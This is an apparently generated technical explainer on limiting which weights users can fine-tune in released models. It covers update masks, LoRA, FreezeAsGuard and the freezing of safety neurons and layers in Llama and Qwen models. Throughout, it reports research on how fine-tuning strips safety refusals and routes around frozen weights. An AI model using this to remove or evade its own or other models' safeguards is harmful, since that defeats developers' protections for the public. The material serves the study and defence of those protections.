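# Technical mechanisms for restricting which parameters downstream users can update in released models

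## What it means to limit which weights others can change

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what it computes, such as the next word in a sentence or the pixels in a picture. Developers who release a model usually expect other people to adapt it, ordinarily by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning can change any weight, but developers sometimes want to limit which ones a downstream user (anyone else who adapts the model after its release) can change. The aim might be to let users teach the model a new language without altering whatever makes it refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have proposed technical ways to do this, ranging from a simple list of weights to leave unchanged to encryption and special hardware.

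### One step of fine-tuning

Training software handles weights in named blocks, or tensors; one matrix of one layer is a typical tensor. A training step has two passes, in the account that PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) gives to newcomers to PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. In the forward pass the software runs an example through the model and measures how far the output falls from the wanted one. That error is the loss. In the backward pass it works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose a little; this rate is the weight's gradient. A separate routine, the optimizer, then moves every weight a short way against its gradient. Write θ for the list of weights, g for their gradients and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. The simplest version is then

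θ' = θ − ηg

An update mask, m, is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight or per tensor, in which 1 means trainable and 0 means frozen. Multiplying it into the gradient entry by entry (the symbol ⊙) gives

θ' = θ − η(m ⊙ g)

Suppose a model has three weights, θ = (1, 2, 3), with gradients g = (0.5, −1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.1. An unmasked step gives (0.95, 2.1, 2.8). With the mask m = (1, 0, 1), the product m ⊙ g is (0.5, 0, 2) and the step gives (0.95, 2, 2.8), so the middle weight keeps its released value. A developer can write such a mask by hand or let a training procedure choose it, as in one method for image models.

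The formula is right for plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune with a more elaborate optimizer, often AdamW. According to PyTorch's *AdamW* documentation, this optimizer shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the gradient (weight decay), and it updates weights using a running average of past gradients instead of the current one alone (momentum). Either can change a weight whose gradient is zero. At the default settings, weight decay alone would reduce the middle weight from 2 to 1.99998 after one step and to about 1.81 after ten thousand.

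Momentum can change a weight that is meant to be frozen. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a contributor called ptrblck freezes a single weight after some earlier updates and gives the Adam optimizer a gradient of exactly zero. The weight still jumps from −2.6148 to −3.1908 because Adam is still averaging in the old gradients. PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad* page explains that the optimizer takes a step when the gradient is zero but skips the weight when the gradient is missing. Users usually freeze a whole tensor before training and keep it frozen, so the gradient is missing and the weights don't change. The problem arises when they use masks to freeze individual weights inside a tensor.

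So the mask has to apply to the whole update. If Δ is the full change that the optimizer proposes, including decay and momentum, the safe rule is θ' = θ + m ⊙ Δ. To freeze single weights, Thomas recommends in another forum thread, *How can i freeze weights in element-wise*, keeping the fixed values in a separate store and using the mask to select which store the model reads each entry from. Overwriting the frozen entries after each step can give a different result, because some optimizers use the whole tensor to compute the update.

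A user can freeze every weight and still end up with a file that differs from the released one, because some image models also store running averages of the data that passes through certain layers. These averages are not weights, and according to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, users are responsible for taking the model out of training mode when the averages should not change.

### Training new weights and leaving the old ones alone

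Another way to hold released weights fixed is to train only new ones. An adapter is a small set of new trainable weights that a user adds to a frozen model. The leading kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and computes with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and it caps the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. B starts at zero, so before any training the model behaves exactly as released.

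A rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix has r × (d + k) trainable weights. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, and its rank-16 adapter holds 16 × 8192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory, not to restrict users. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The released weights W₀ stay fixed only while the adapter BA is kept separate. Users often compute W₀ + BA once and store the result, as Hu and colleagues suggest, so that the adapter doesn't slow the model down. Nearly every number in the merged matrix then differs from the released one, even though the user trained less than 1% as many numbers.

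A small adapter can also change a great deal of what the model does. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The adapters did as well on small and medium instruction datasets. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. For an eight-billion-weight Llama model, rank 1 means about three million trainable weights, under 0.04% of the total. The adapters did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded their capacity, and in some settings when the training batches were large. For most ordinary fine-tuning, then, a user who cannot change any released weights can still teach the model about as much by training an adapter as full fine-tuning would.

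### Who runs the optimizer

A mask is a rule about the update step, so whoever runs that step decides whether to apply it. Who runs it depends on how the model is released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models no outsider can reach to models whose weights, data and code anyone can freely download. A slightly different division is more useful for describing who can change which weights.

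| Form of release | What the user gets | Who runs the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers from a model on someone else's servers | The developer, before release |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A way to submit training data and a few settings | The developer |
| Adapter-only platform | Permission to attach an adapter or separate module to a model that the host runs | The host or the user, on the added weights only |
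| Partly protected weights | A download with most weights open and a small part under the developer's protection | The user, on the open part |
| Full download | Every weight | The user |

A developer who hosts fine-tuning can apply any mask, and customers may never know. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's service allowed users to set a multiplier on the learning rate but not the rate itself. The paper assumes the service used LoRA because the documentation did not explain how the training worked.

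Controlling the fine-tuning procedure does not guarantee its outcome, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to evidence that fine-tuning can undermine safety training in hosted models as well as downloaded ones. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can still monitor and limit usage, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

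The partly protected form is the newest and the least settled. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a release in which the user fully controls the data, optimizer and training code for the exposed weights, while the developer hardens a small set of safety-critical weights.

### Why a downloaded file is open to any edit

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, and users run and train the model on their own machines. The weights are numbers stored in a file, and any program with permission to write to that file can change them.

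Freezing a model's weights does not prevent downstream users from changing them. In an official PyTorch tutorial, the reader downloads an image classifier and freezes every weight with a two-line loop that sets a flag called requires_grad to False. The flag tells the training software on the reader's machine not to compute gradients for those weights, but it does not alter the weights themselves. If the reader deletes the two lines, every weight can be trained. The tutorial then has the reader replace the model's last layer with a new, trainable one. A mask over the existing weights would not cover this new layer.

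Developers have tried to add restrictions around the model file. They can attach a licence, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. They can also ship filters that screen inputs and outputs, but a user who holds the model can easily switch these off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The same paper concludes that people can undo the safeguards inside any model's weights with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. Developers also can't take a release back, since copies survive after a hosting site removes the original.

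This leaves a developer of downloadable weights with fewer options than the word "frozen" suggests. The developer can try to make unwanted training expensive or unproductive, prevent users from accessing some of the weights, or accept that edits will happen and make them detectable, for example by publishing a hash of the original.

### Three kinds of user

How much the restriction mechanism matters depends on the user. For a compliant user, who reads the instructions and wants to follow them, a published list of frozen tensors is enough, provided the training code applies the mask correctly.

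Careless users, probably the most common kind, can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to or thinking about it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites a series of studies in which safety alignment (the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends) degraded after fine-tuning on harmless examples from standard datasets. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, bases its threat model on an "unintentional adversary" who trains in the ordinary way on harmless data. Good defaults can help, because if the released training script freezes the right weights, most careless users will leave them frozen.

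A determined user will delete the two lines that impose the limit. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but worry about the few who are highly motivated. Even so, Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A determined user can also upload the altered model, so others can use it without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves. Huang and colleagues criticise existing defences against harmful fine-tuning for tending to rely on downstream users following extra safety procedures, because the people these defences are meant to stop can ignore them.

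### What developers want, and what a limit costs

Most of the research aims to preserve safety alignment. A developer may also want to block particular uses while leaving the rest open. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some developers also want commercial control. Kapoor and colleagues note that model licences may forbid using a model to compete with the company that made it. A technical limit could serve the same purpose, and it would look the same from outside as one that protects safety.

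The reasons for releasing weights at all count against these motives. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) worry mainly about open fine-tuning, but they credit it with adapting language models to minority languages that no central developer would get round to supporting. They also credit it with research that outsiders could not otherwise have done, such as the discovery that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". They add that it keeps large companies and states from being the only ones to control the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues mention uses in legal drafting and medical note-taking, and add that people can run the model on their own devices without sending sensitive data to anyone.

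Freezing weights that nobody needs to change when adapting the model does no harm, but freezing weights that matter for Yoruba translation seriously hinders anyone adapting the model for that task, and the developer may not know in advance which weights it has frozen. Limits on changing safety behaviour also have a drawback. Kapoor and colleagues count it as a benefit of open models that many people, not only the developer, decide what counts as acceptable output. They cite researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and need a model without safety filters. A mask that stops users from removing the model's refusals leaves that decision to the developer.

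### Unchanged weights, unchanged behaviour, and a way to check

When people say that a limit held, they may mean one of three things. The first is that every frozen weight still has the value the developer released. The second is that the model's behaviour has not changed; for example, it still refuses what it used to refuse. The third is that someone with no reason to trust the user can verify one of the first two.

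Freezing some of a model's weights does not necessarily preserve its behaviour. If the three-weight model outputs the sum of its weights, the masked step changes that output from 6 to 5.75. The mask keeps the frozen weights fixed, but the free weights are part of the same sum. LoRA changes behaviour in this way on a large scale while keeping the entire original model fixed. Weights can also change without affecting behaviour. In a network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, doubling the first matrix and halving the second leaves every output the same. So a developer who freezes weights to preserve a behaviour needs separate evidence that those weights produce the behaviour and that the trainable ones cannot override them.

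Checking compliance is another problem. A user who left every frozen weight unchanged may be unable to prove it without handing over a private model. Comparing the modified file with the original shows only which weights changed, and only someone who has the file can do it. Testing the model's refusals covers only the prompts used and the copy tested. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a released model provides little information about the versions others derive from it. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can have the reverse problem, because they have to trust the developer's account of which weights changed.

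## A learned mask of frozen tensors for image models

A developer who publishes an update mask must first decide which tensors to freeze. In *FreezeAsGuard*, Huang, Wang and Gao (2024) use a training procedure to make that decision for Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable models that generate pictures from text prompts. The mask is meant to make fine-tuning fail on forbidden subjects, such as a particular politician's face, but still work on permitted ones, such as the user's own face.

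Forbidden and permitted subjects are hard to separate because a model learns a new subject by recombining what it already knows. In the paper's example, a model might learn a green beetle by combining "hornet" and "emerald". The weights that help it learn a president's face probably also help it learn everyone else's. Freezing one kind of component throughout the model doesn't solve this. In a trial on captioned Pokémon pictures, freezing the "time embeddings", which tell the model how far along it is in producing an image, worsened FID, a standard quality score where lower is better, from 202 to 213. Freezing a random half of the weights gave 207 in one draw and 216 in another. Some of the gap between the two draws may be noise, but it suggests that the choice of weights matters as well as their number.

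### Two methods that edit the weights instead

The paper's main baselines change the released weights but leave users free to train all of them. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which removes a subject from a model so that, for example, a prompt naming an artist produces a more generic image. UCE calculates the new weights from a formula, with no further training, and can erase 100 artistic styles in a single edit. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the edit changes two matrices in the model's cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image.

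*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) is designed to make the forbidden subject hard to learn. It uses nested optimization, with one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates a user fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject, and the outer loop changes the released weights so that this fine-tuning ends with a higher loss. FreezeAsGuard has the same nested structure, but its outer loop adjusts which tensors the user may train and leaves the released weights unchanged.

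### How the two loops train the mask

Stable Diffusion learns by removing noise. The training software adds random noise to a picture, the model predicts what was added, and the loss measures the error. The network that makes this prediction has at least 686 tensors in most current models, according to Huang, Wang and Gao, and the mask has one entry for each. The paper uses 1 for frozen, so the formulas here reverse its mask to keep 1 for trainable. With θ_released for the published weights and θ_tuned for the fine-tuned ones, the masked model is

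θ(m) = m ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_released

The inner loop plays the part of the user. It adjusts θ_tuned to reduce the loss on forbidden and permitted pictures together:

L_inner = L_forbidden + L_permitted

The outer loop plays the part of the developer and adjusts the mask to reduce a different loss:

L_outer = −λ₁L_forbidden + λ₂L_permitted + (s − ρ)²

The minus sign makes the outer loss fall when the fine-tuned model does badly on forbidden pictures. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ correct for having more pictures of one kind than the other. In the last term, s is the share of tensors currently frozen and ρ is the share the developer wants to freeze, so the penalty grows as s moves away from ρ. A target of 30% means freezing about 206 of 686 tensors, which may not be 30% of the weights because tensors differ in size.

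Gradient descent works by small steps, and an entry that can only be 0 or 1 has no small steps to take. So the procedure gives each tensor an adjustable number w and computes its mask entry as

m = σ(w/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature T controls how steep the function is, and the paper sets it to 0.2. At that temperature, a w of 0.5 gives a mask entry of 0.92, compared with 0.62 at a temperature of 1. An entry of 0.92 means the model uses a blend of 92% of the fine-tuned value and 8% of the released one.

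The outer loop uses two lists of numbers to decide whether to freeze a tensor: d, the change that fine-tuning has made to the tensor, and g, the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the tensor. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives roughly how much the outer loss rises if the change stays. For a tensor of two weights with d = (0.02, −0.01) and g = (3, 1), the sum is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. Since this is positive, training the tensor helps the forbidden subjects more than the permitted ones, so the outer loop lowers the tensor's mask entry towards freezing.

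Strictly, the inner loop should finish fine-tuning before each change to the mask, but this would take a great deal of computation. Huang, Wang and Gao noticed that the fine-tuning loss drops mostly in the first five to ten steps and then fluctuates wildly, so they run ten steps, update the mask, and carry the fine-tuned weights over to the next round. The procedure starts from a fully fine-tuned model with nearly every tensor trainable and freezes more tensors as it goes.

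At the end, the method rounds every mask entry to 0 or 1. Rounding could miss the target frozen share. For example, if every entry were 0.7, the average frozen share would be 30%, but rounding would set every entry to 1 and freeze nothing. The low temperature makes this less likely because it pushes entries towards 0 or 1. The finished mask covers whole tensors, so a user can apply it with the ordinary `requires_grad` flag.

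### Portraits of public figures

The main experiment uses 8,703 web photographs of 25 public figures. Huang, Wang and Gao picked ten of these people at random as forbidden classes and ten as permitted classes. They trained the mask on about 100 photographs of each person, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps on different photographs. Sixteen volunteers rated how likely each generated image was to show the same person as a real photograph, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The face-recognition software FaceNet-512 also measured the distance between generated and real faces, where a larger distance means less resemblance.

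| Method | Rating, forbidden | Rating, permitted | Face distance, forbidden | Face distance, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| UCE | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| IMMA | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Random mask, 30% frozen | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Learned mask, 30% frozen | 3.6 | 6.0 | 0.482 | 0.449 |
| Random mask, 50% frozen | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
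| Learned mask, 50% frozen | 2.1 | 4.3 | 0.530 | 0.499 |

The comparison with random masks is the best evidence that the training procedure works. With 30% of tensors frozen, the learned mask cut the forbidden rating to 3.6 and left the permitted rating at 6.0, while a random mask of the same size gave 5.9 for both. Freezing half the tensors lowered the forbidden rating to 2.1 but also lowered the permitted rating to 4.3.

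The face-recognition scores are much less impressive. Before fine-tuning, the distance between the model's faces and the real ones was 0.96. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.436, and fine-tuning with 30% of the tensors frozen by the mask reduced it to 0.482. By this measure, the mask prevented only about 9% of the learning. The paper describes the resulting portraits as unrecognizable, but a rating of 3.6 is close to the middle of the scale. The volunteers may have been reacting to the stretched faces and duplicated figures seen in some of the paper's examples. If the worry is that people will believe a fake portrait, the volunteers' ratings matter more than the software's scores, though the volunteers were all college students, 14 of them men. The software's scores are better evidence of how much the model learned.

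The abstract also combines results from two different masks when it reports 37% stronger mitigation than the baselines with less than 5% impact on permitted uses. The 37% matches the advantage over UCE, measured with another version of FaceNet, when half the tensors were frozen. By the same measure, that mask made permitted portraits 16% worse than full fine-tuning did. The figure of less than 5% comes from the 30% mask, whose advantage over UCE was about 9%.

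Two features of the experiment make it hard to know how the mask would perform in ordinary use. The data that trained the mask included the ten permitted people, but it would not include a real user's face. The forbidden list was also short, whereas a real list of public figures could include thousands. Compared with full fine-tuning, the 30% mask increased the face distance by 0.070 with two forbidden people but by only 0.046 with ten. The best masks also differ considerably between forbidden subjects, so a developer who adds a name would probably have to train and publish a new mask.

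### Artworks and explicit images

For artworks, Huang, Wang and Gao chose one forbidden and one permitted artist from a set of 1,134 images by five digital artists. Freezing 30% of the tensors in Stable Diffusion 2.1 lowered the forbidden artist's rating only from 5.9 to 5.7. They attributed this to artists' styles differing more than faces do, and settled on freezing 70%. The forbidden artist's rating then fell to 1.7, compared with 4.9 under a random mask of the same size. The permitted artist's rating also fell, from 5.4 to 3.8, which is a large loss and slightly worse than the 4.2 under random freezing. In an automated comparison of styles, the learned mask did better than the random one for the permitted artist. With only one artist on each side, the result may depend heavily on which two were drawn.

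In the explicit-content experiment, the forbidden class was a set of 2,000 explicit images and the permitted class was 803 company logos. A detector added up the probabilities that each generated image showed any of five exposed body parts. Full fine-tuning raised this score from 0.47 to 1.29. When the learned mask froze 70% of tensors, the score rose to 0.87, about half as large an increase. With a random mask, it rose to 1.12. The score for how well logos matched their prompts fell slightly, from 32.79 to 31.56, compared with 28.66 under random freezing. But logos have little in common with nude photographs, so a mask could do well on this test by damaging the model's ability to draw human bodies in general. Using fashion photographs or life drawings as the permitted class would have been a harder test of selectivity.

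### Who would apply the mask

The first version of Huang and Gao's *FreezeAsGuard* (2024) proposes that publishers enforce the mask through their fine-tuning interfaces. This works if the interface is a hosted service, because the publisher then runs the optimizer. However, the paper's example is Diffusers, an open-source library from Hugging Face that people can run and edit on their own machines.

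In the second version, Huang, Wang and Gao rely on published instructions. They argue that most people who adapt models illegally are not professionals and follow the publisher's directions, but they give no evidence. They also offer users an incentive, since training fewer tensors takes less memory and time. The largest savings, 48% of memory and 21% of time, come from a mask that freezes 80% of the tensors. At the 30% recommended for portraits, memory use falls by 23%, from 18.28 to 14.15 gigabytes, and training time by 13%.

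These savings are relative to full fine-tuning, but Huang and Gao acknowledge that most people already save memory with LoRA or with prompt tuning, which trains a representation of the prompt. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) still lists LoRA among the usual ways to adapt image models. Huang and Gao treat full fine-tuning as the harder case because adapters have fewer weights for learning a forbidden subject. That is plausible, but an adapter can also work around frozen weights, and their experiments do not test masks against adapters.

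Users who would never make forbidden images still face the mask's drawbacks if they follow the instructions, even though there is no misuse to prevent. People are also unlikely to fine-tune a model on 100 photographs of a senator by accident. The mask could stop only people who want a forbidden picture, run the official training script, and give up when the results look wrong. There may be many of them, but they can also download a model that someone more skilled has trained without the mask.

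This also makes the comparison with UCE and IMMA unfair, because the tests let users of those models train any tensors but assume that FreezeAsGuard users obey the mask. Huang, Wang and Gao criticise UCE and IMMA because users can fine-tune a forgotten subject back into the model, and they call their own mitigation "irreversible". But a FreezeAsGuard user who ignores the mask gets the result in the first row of the table, a rating of 6.7. Zheng and Yeh say that licences lack "real enforcing power", and the same is true of published instructions.

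### Work since 2024

The later method most similar to FreezeAsGuard is *Coffee* (2025), which also restricts fine-tuning. The developer describes an unwanted concept in ordinary words. During fine-tuning, an extra term in the loss keeps the similarity between the user's prompts and that concept roughly constant, so that the prompts don't come to stand for it. The developer can change the concept without retraining anything, whereas FreezeAsGuard would need a new mask. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) changes the gradients to steer each update away from directions that would teach the model a restricted concept. Both methods work only if whoever runs the training chooses to include them.

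Other researchers have continued IMMA's approach of making the released weights hard to adapt, which does not require the user's cooperation. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found that IMMA damaged performance on permitted subjects, so in *GIFT* they added a second objective to protect it. When they fine-tuned their model on Van Gogh's paintings, it produced nothing in his style until about step 600. After that it reproduced something like the training pictures but could not apply the style to new subjects.

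These defences depend on accurately simulating the user's fine-tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that protection from IMMA and three related methods weakened substantially when the real fine-tuning differed from the simulation. They did not test FreezeAsGuard, but it also learns its mask using an inner loop that simulates one kind of training.

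The number of simulated training steps also matters. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained a model to spoil edits of pictures that artists had marked as protected, and to keep doing so after someone tried to train the behaviour away. When they simulated only three to five steps of that later training, the protection disappeared within one pass through the training data. A longer simulation preserved it for all 20 passes they tested. FreezeAsGuard falls in between, since it simulates ten steps at a time but carries the weights forward. The longer simulation also made the model worse at reproducing unprotected pictures, and Kang and colleagues describe the protection as a delay, "not security". They suggest that a better choice of parameters to train might reduce the damage.

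## Freezing the neurons and layers that carry safety alignment

The mask for image models came from simulating a user's training. Researchers who work on language models have mostly tried a more direct method. They look for the weights that a model relies on when it refuses harmful requests and freeze them, leaving the user free to train the rest. This method assumes that a developer can find those weights and that training the others cannot undo the refusals. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, at least for some models. The second tends to hold for small amounts of training but fail for larger ones.

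### Locating the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave each weight a safety score and a utility score. The safety score estimates how much the model depends on the weight when it refuses a harmful request, and the utility score does the same for ordinary instructions. Their main formula, SNIP, comes from earlier work on shrinking networks:

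importance = |weight × gradient|, averaged over the examples in a dataset

The absolute value of a weight times its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.1. The safety score used a dataset of 420 harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and the utility score used a general instruction dataset with its safety-related examples removed.

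A high safety score is not enough to pick out a weight, because a model also needs general language ability to understand a request and write a grammatical refusal. When Wei and colleagues set the top-scoring safety weights to zero, the model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. So they subtracted one list from the other. In each row of a matrix, they took the weights with the highest safety scores and dropped any that also had high utility scores. If weights 2, 5 and 7 lead a row for safety and weights 5 and 9 lead it for utility, the method keeps 2 and 7. The weights that remained made up less than 3% of the model. Zeroing them removed nearly all refusals but left accuracy above 0.5. (The paper calls single weights "neurons", though the word usually means a unit that combines many weights.)

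Other studies have located safety alignment in different parts of the model. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found safety neurons that made up less than 1% of the weights and lay in the first several layers. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also found sparse safety neurons, which were consistent across repeated trials but overlapped heavily with the neurons that make a model helpful. These findings can all be correct, because each study used its own test of whether a part matters, but a developer would freeze different parts depending on which study they followed.

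### The 2024 freezing test

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on harmless examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca while freezing increasing shares of its weights, starting with those that had the highest safety scores. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
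|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues consider the freeze effective only when fine-tuning uses ten examples and more than half of these neurons are frozen. Even then, the model answered nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. That freeze covers more than twenty times as many weights as the 3% whose removal destroyed the refusals. The results don't include a random freeze of the same size for comparison, so some of the benefit may have come from training fewer weights.

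Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways through the network that bypass the frozen weights. Even if the released model needs certain weights to refuse, training can break refusals by changing others. But this was an early test on one model, and they froze scattered weights, so most matrices probably still had some trainable ones. Later studies froze whole layers.

### Where freezing has helped

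The best-known method for freezing layers, from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, blocks all updates to the middle layers during fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later tested it on harder data in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* and reported that it largely preserves refusals where full fine-tuning destroys them.

One result in favour of freezing comes from a study of forgetting. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model to answer questions about invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. A single pass through half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half to at least 96%, so the model still had the facts but had stopped using them for the task.

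Safety behaved in the same way. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of complete obedience removed its refusals, and training it on ten refusals restored about 99% of them. The bottom layers, those closest to the input, seemed to contribute most to this kind of forgetting, so Zheng and colleagues froze them and the input embeddings, which turn pieces of text into numbers. They also tried this freeze on three kinds of ordinary learning. In the table, the jailbreak rate is their name for the attack success rate, and higher is better in the other columns.

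| Layers frozen | Jailbreak rate | Learning a series of instruction tasks | Editing facts | Learning new concepts in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 47.38 | 62.47 | 35.98 |
| Bottom 3 | 79.61% | 53.20 | 53.75 | 33.74 |
| Bottom 6 | 1.15% | 51.91 | 51.49 | 30.27 |

Freezing six of the model's 32 layers preserved almost all of its refusals, while freezing three preserved only about a fifth. Models with frozen layers did better on instruction tasks, which resemble what a chat model already does, because they forgot less between tasks. But they did worse on tasks that required new facts. With six layers frozen, success at editing facts fell by 11 points, and by more than 15 points on rephrased questions.

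The columns come from three different models, so they do not show how much Llama-2-7B-Chat would lose. The loss also depends on when the freeze begins. When Zheng and colleagues let the model learn the first task freely and then froze only one layer, editing success rose to 70.88, higher than with no freeze. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing methods as effective for baseline safety but inherently limiting for adaptation. That description fits the results on new facts better than those on instruction tasks.

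Zheng and colleagues say their safety result was meant to show that this kind of forgetting occurs, not to offer freezing as a defence against jailbreaks. They also trained on only ten examples. Lee and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They froze the bottom 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and fine-tuned the rest on a task dataset in which 5% of the examples were harmful. The model still learned the task and refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before training. A company that hosts fine-tuning could therefore use such a freeze to protect customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. When 15% of the examples were harmful, however, the model refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests.

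### What happens with more harmful data

Lee and colleagues chose those 18 layers by experimenting on a model that had already lost its refusals. They ran it alongside the original and replaced its internal state with the original's at a single layer each time. This did little in the earlier layers, but at a certain depth refusals abruptly returned. The result might suggest that the damage lay in the layers up to that point and that freezing them would prevent it.

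Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the training on harmful examples alone. Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its refusals after training on five or ten examples but lost them with 25. With 100, all six models in the study refused at most 4% of harmful requests, although each had refused more than 90% before. When the researchers repeated the replacement experiment on the frozen Llama model, refusals returned at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. The frozen layers had not changed, so the training had broken refusals in the layers above them. This supports the idea of new pathways that Wei and colleagues proposed.

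Freezing the published safety layers did no better. On the four models for which *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports them, freezing those layers left refusal rates between 0% and 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. The paper's original tests used different data (ordinary instructions and examples with a hidden trigger), so both sets of results can be correct.

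Refusal counts slightly understate how well the freeze worked. Lee and colleagues also used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, and the frozen models had lower unsafe rates in all six cases. On OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of unsafe responses fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it barely changed. Many of the additional safe responses were not standard refusals, and two-thirds of those contained a legal or ethical warning.

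Freezing even more layers did not reliably help. With all but the last one or two layers frozen, four of the six models still refused no more than 13% of harmful requests. The two OLMo models refused between 33% and 96%. They did much better with these layers frozen than with the same number frozen at the other end, so the location of the frozen layers matters in some models.

Before release, a developer can also use a network's ability to build the same behaviour in more than one place. The method in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes safety neurons and gradually removes the most important ones, so that training forms new safety neurons elsewhere. This makes attacks that delete a few safety neurons ineffective, whereas the freezes above are meant to withstand further training.

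### Whether safety has directions of its own

Freezing could fail because the developer chose the wrong weights, or because no set of weights handles safety alone. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested a version of the second explanation on five Llama and Qwen models. It studied directions, which are patterns of change that can involve many weights at once. A group of directions spans a subspace.

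They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version to find the change that alignment made. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each matrix by their share of this change. If the top directions are specific to safety, a harmful fine-tuning update should depend on them much more than a useful one does.

In one experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. They kept only the part of the resulting update that lay in a chosen half of the directions. A separate model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. The results for the smallest Qwen model are typical.

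| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Half of the directions of a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

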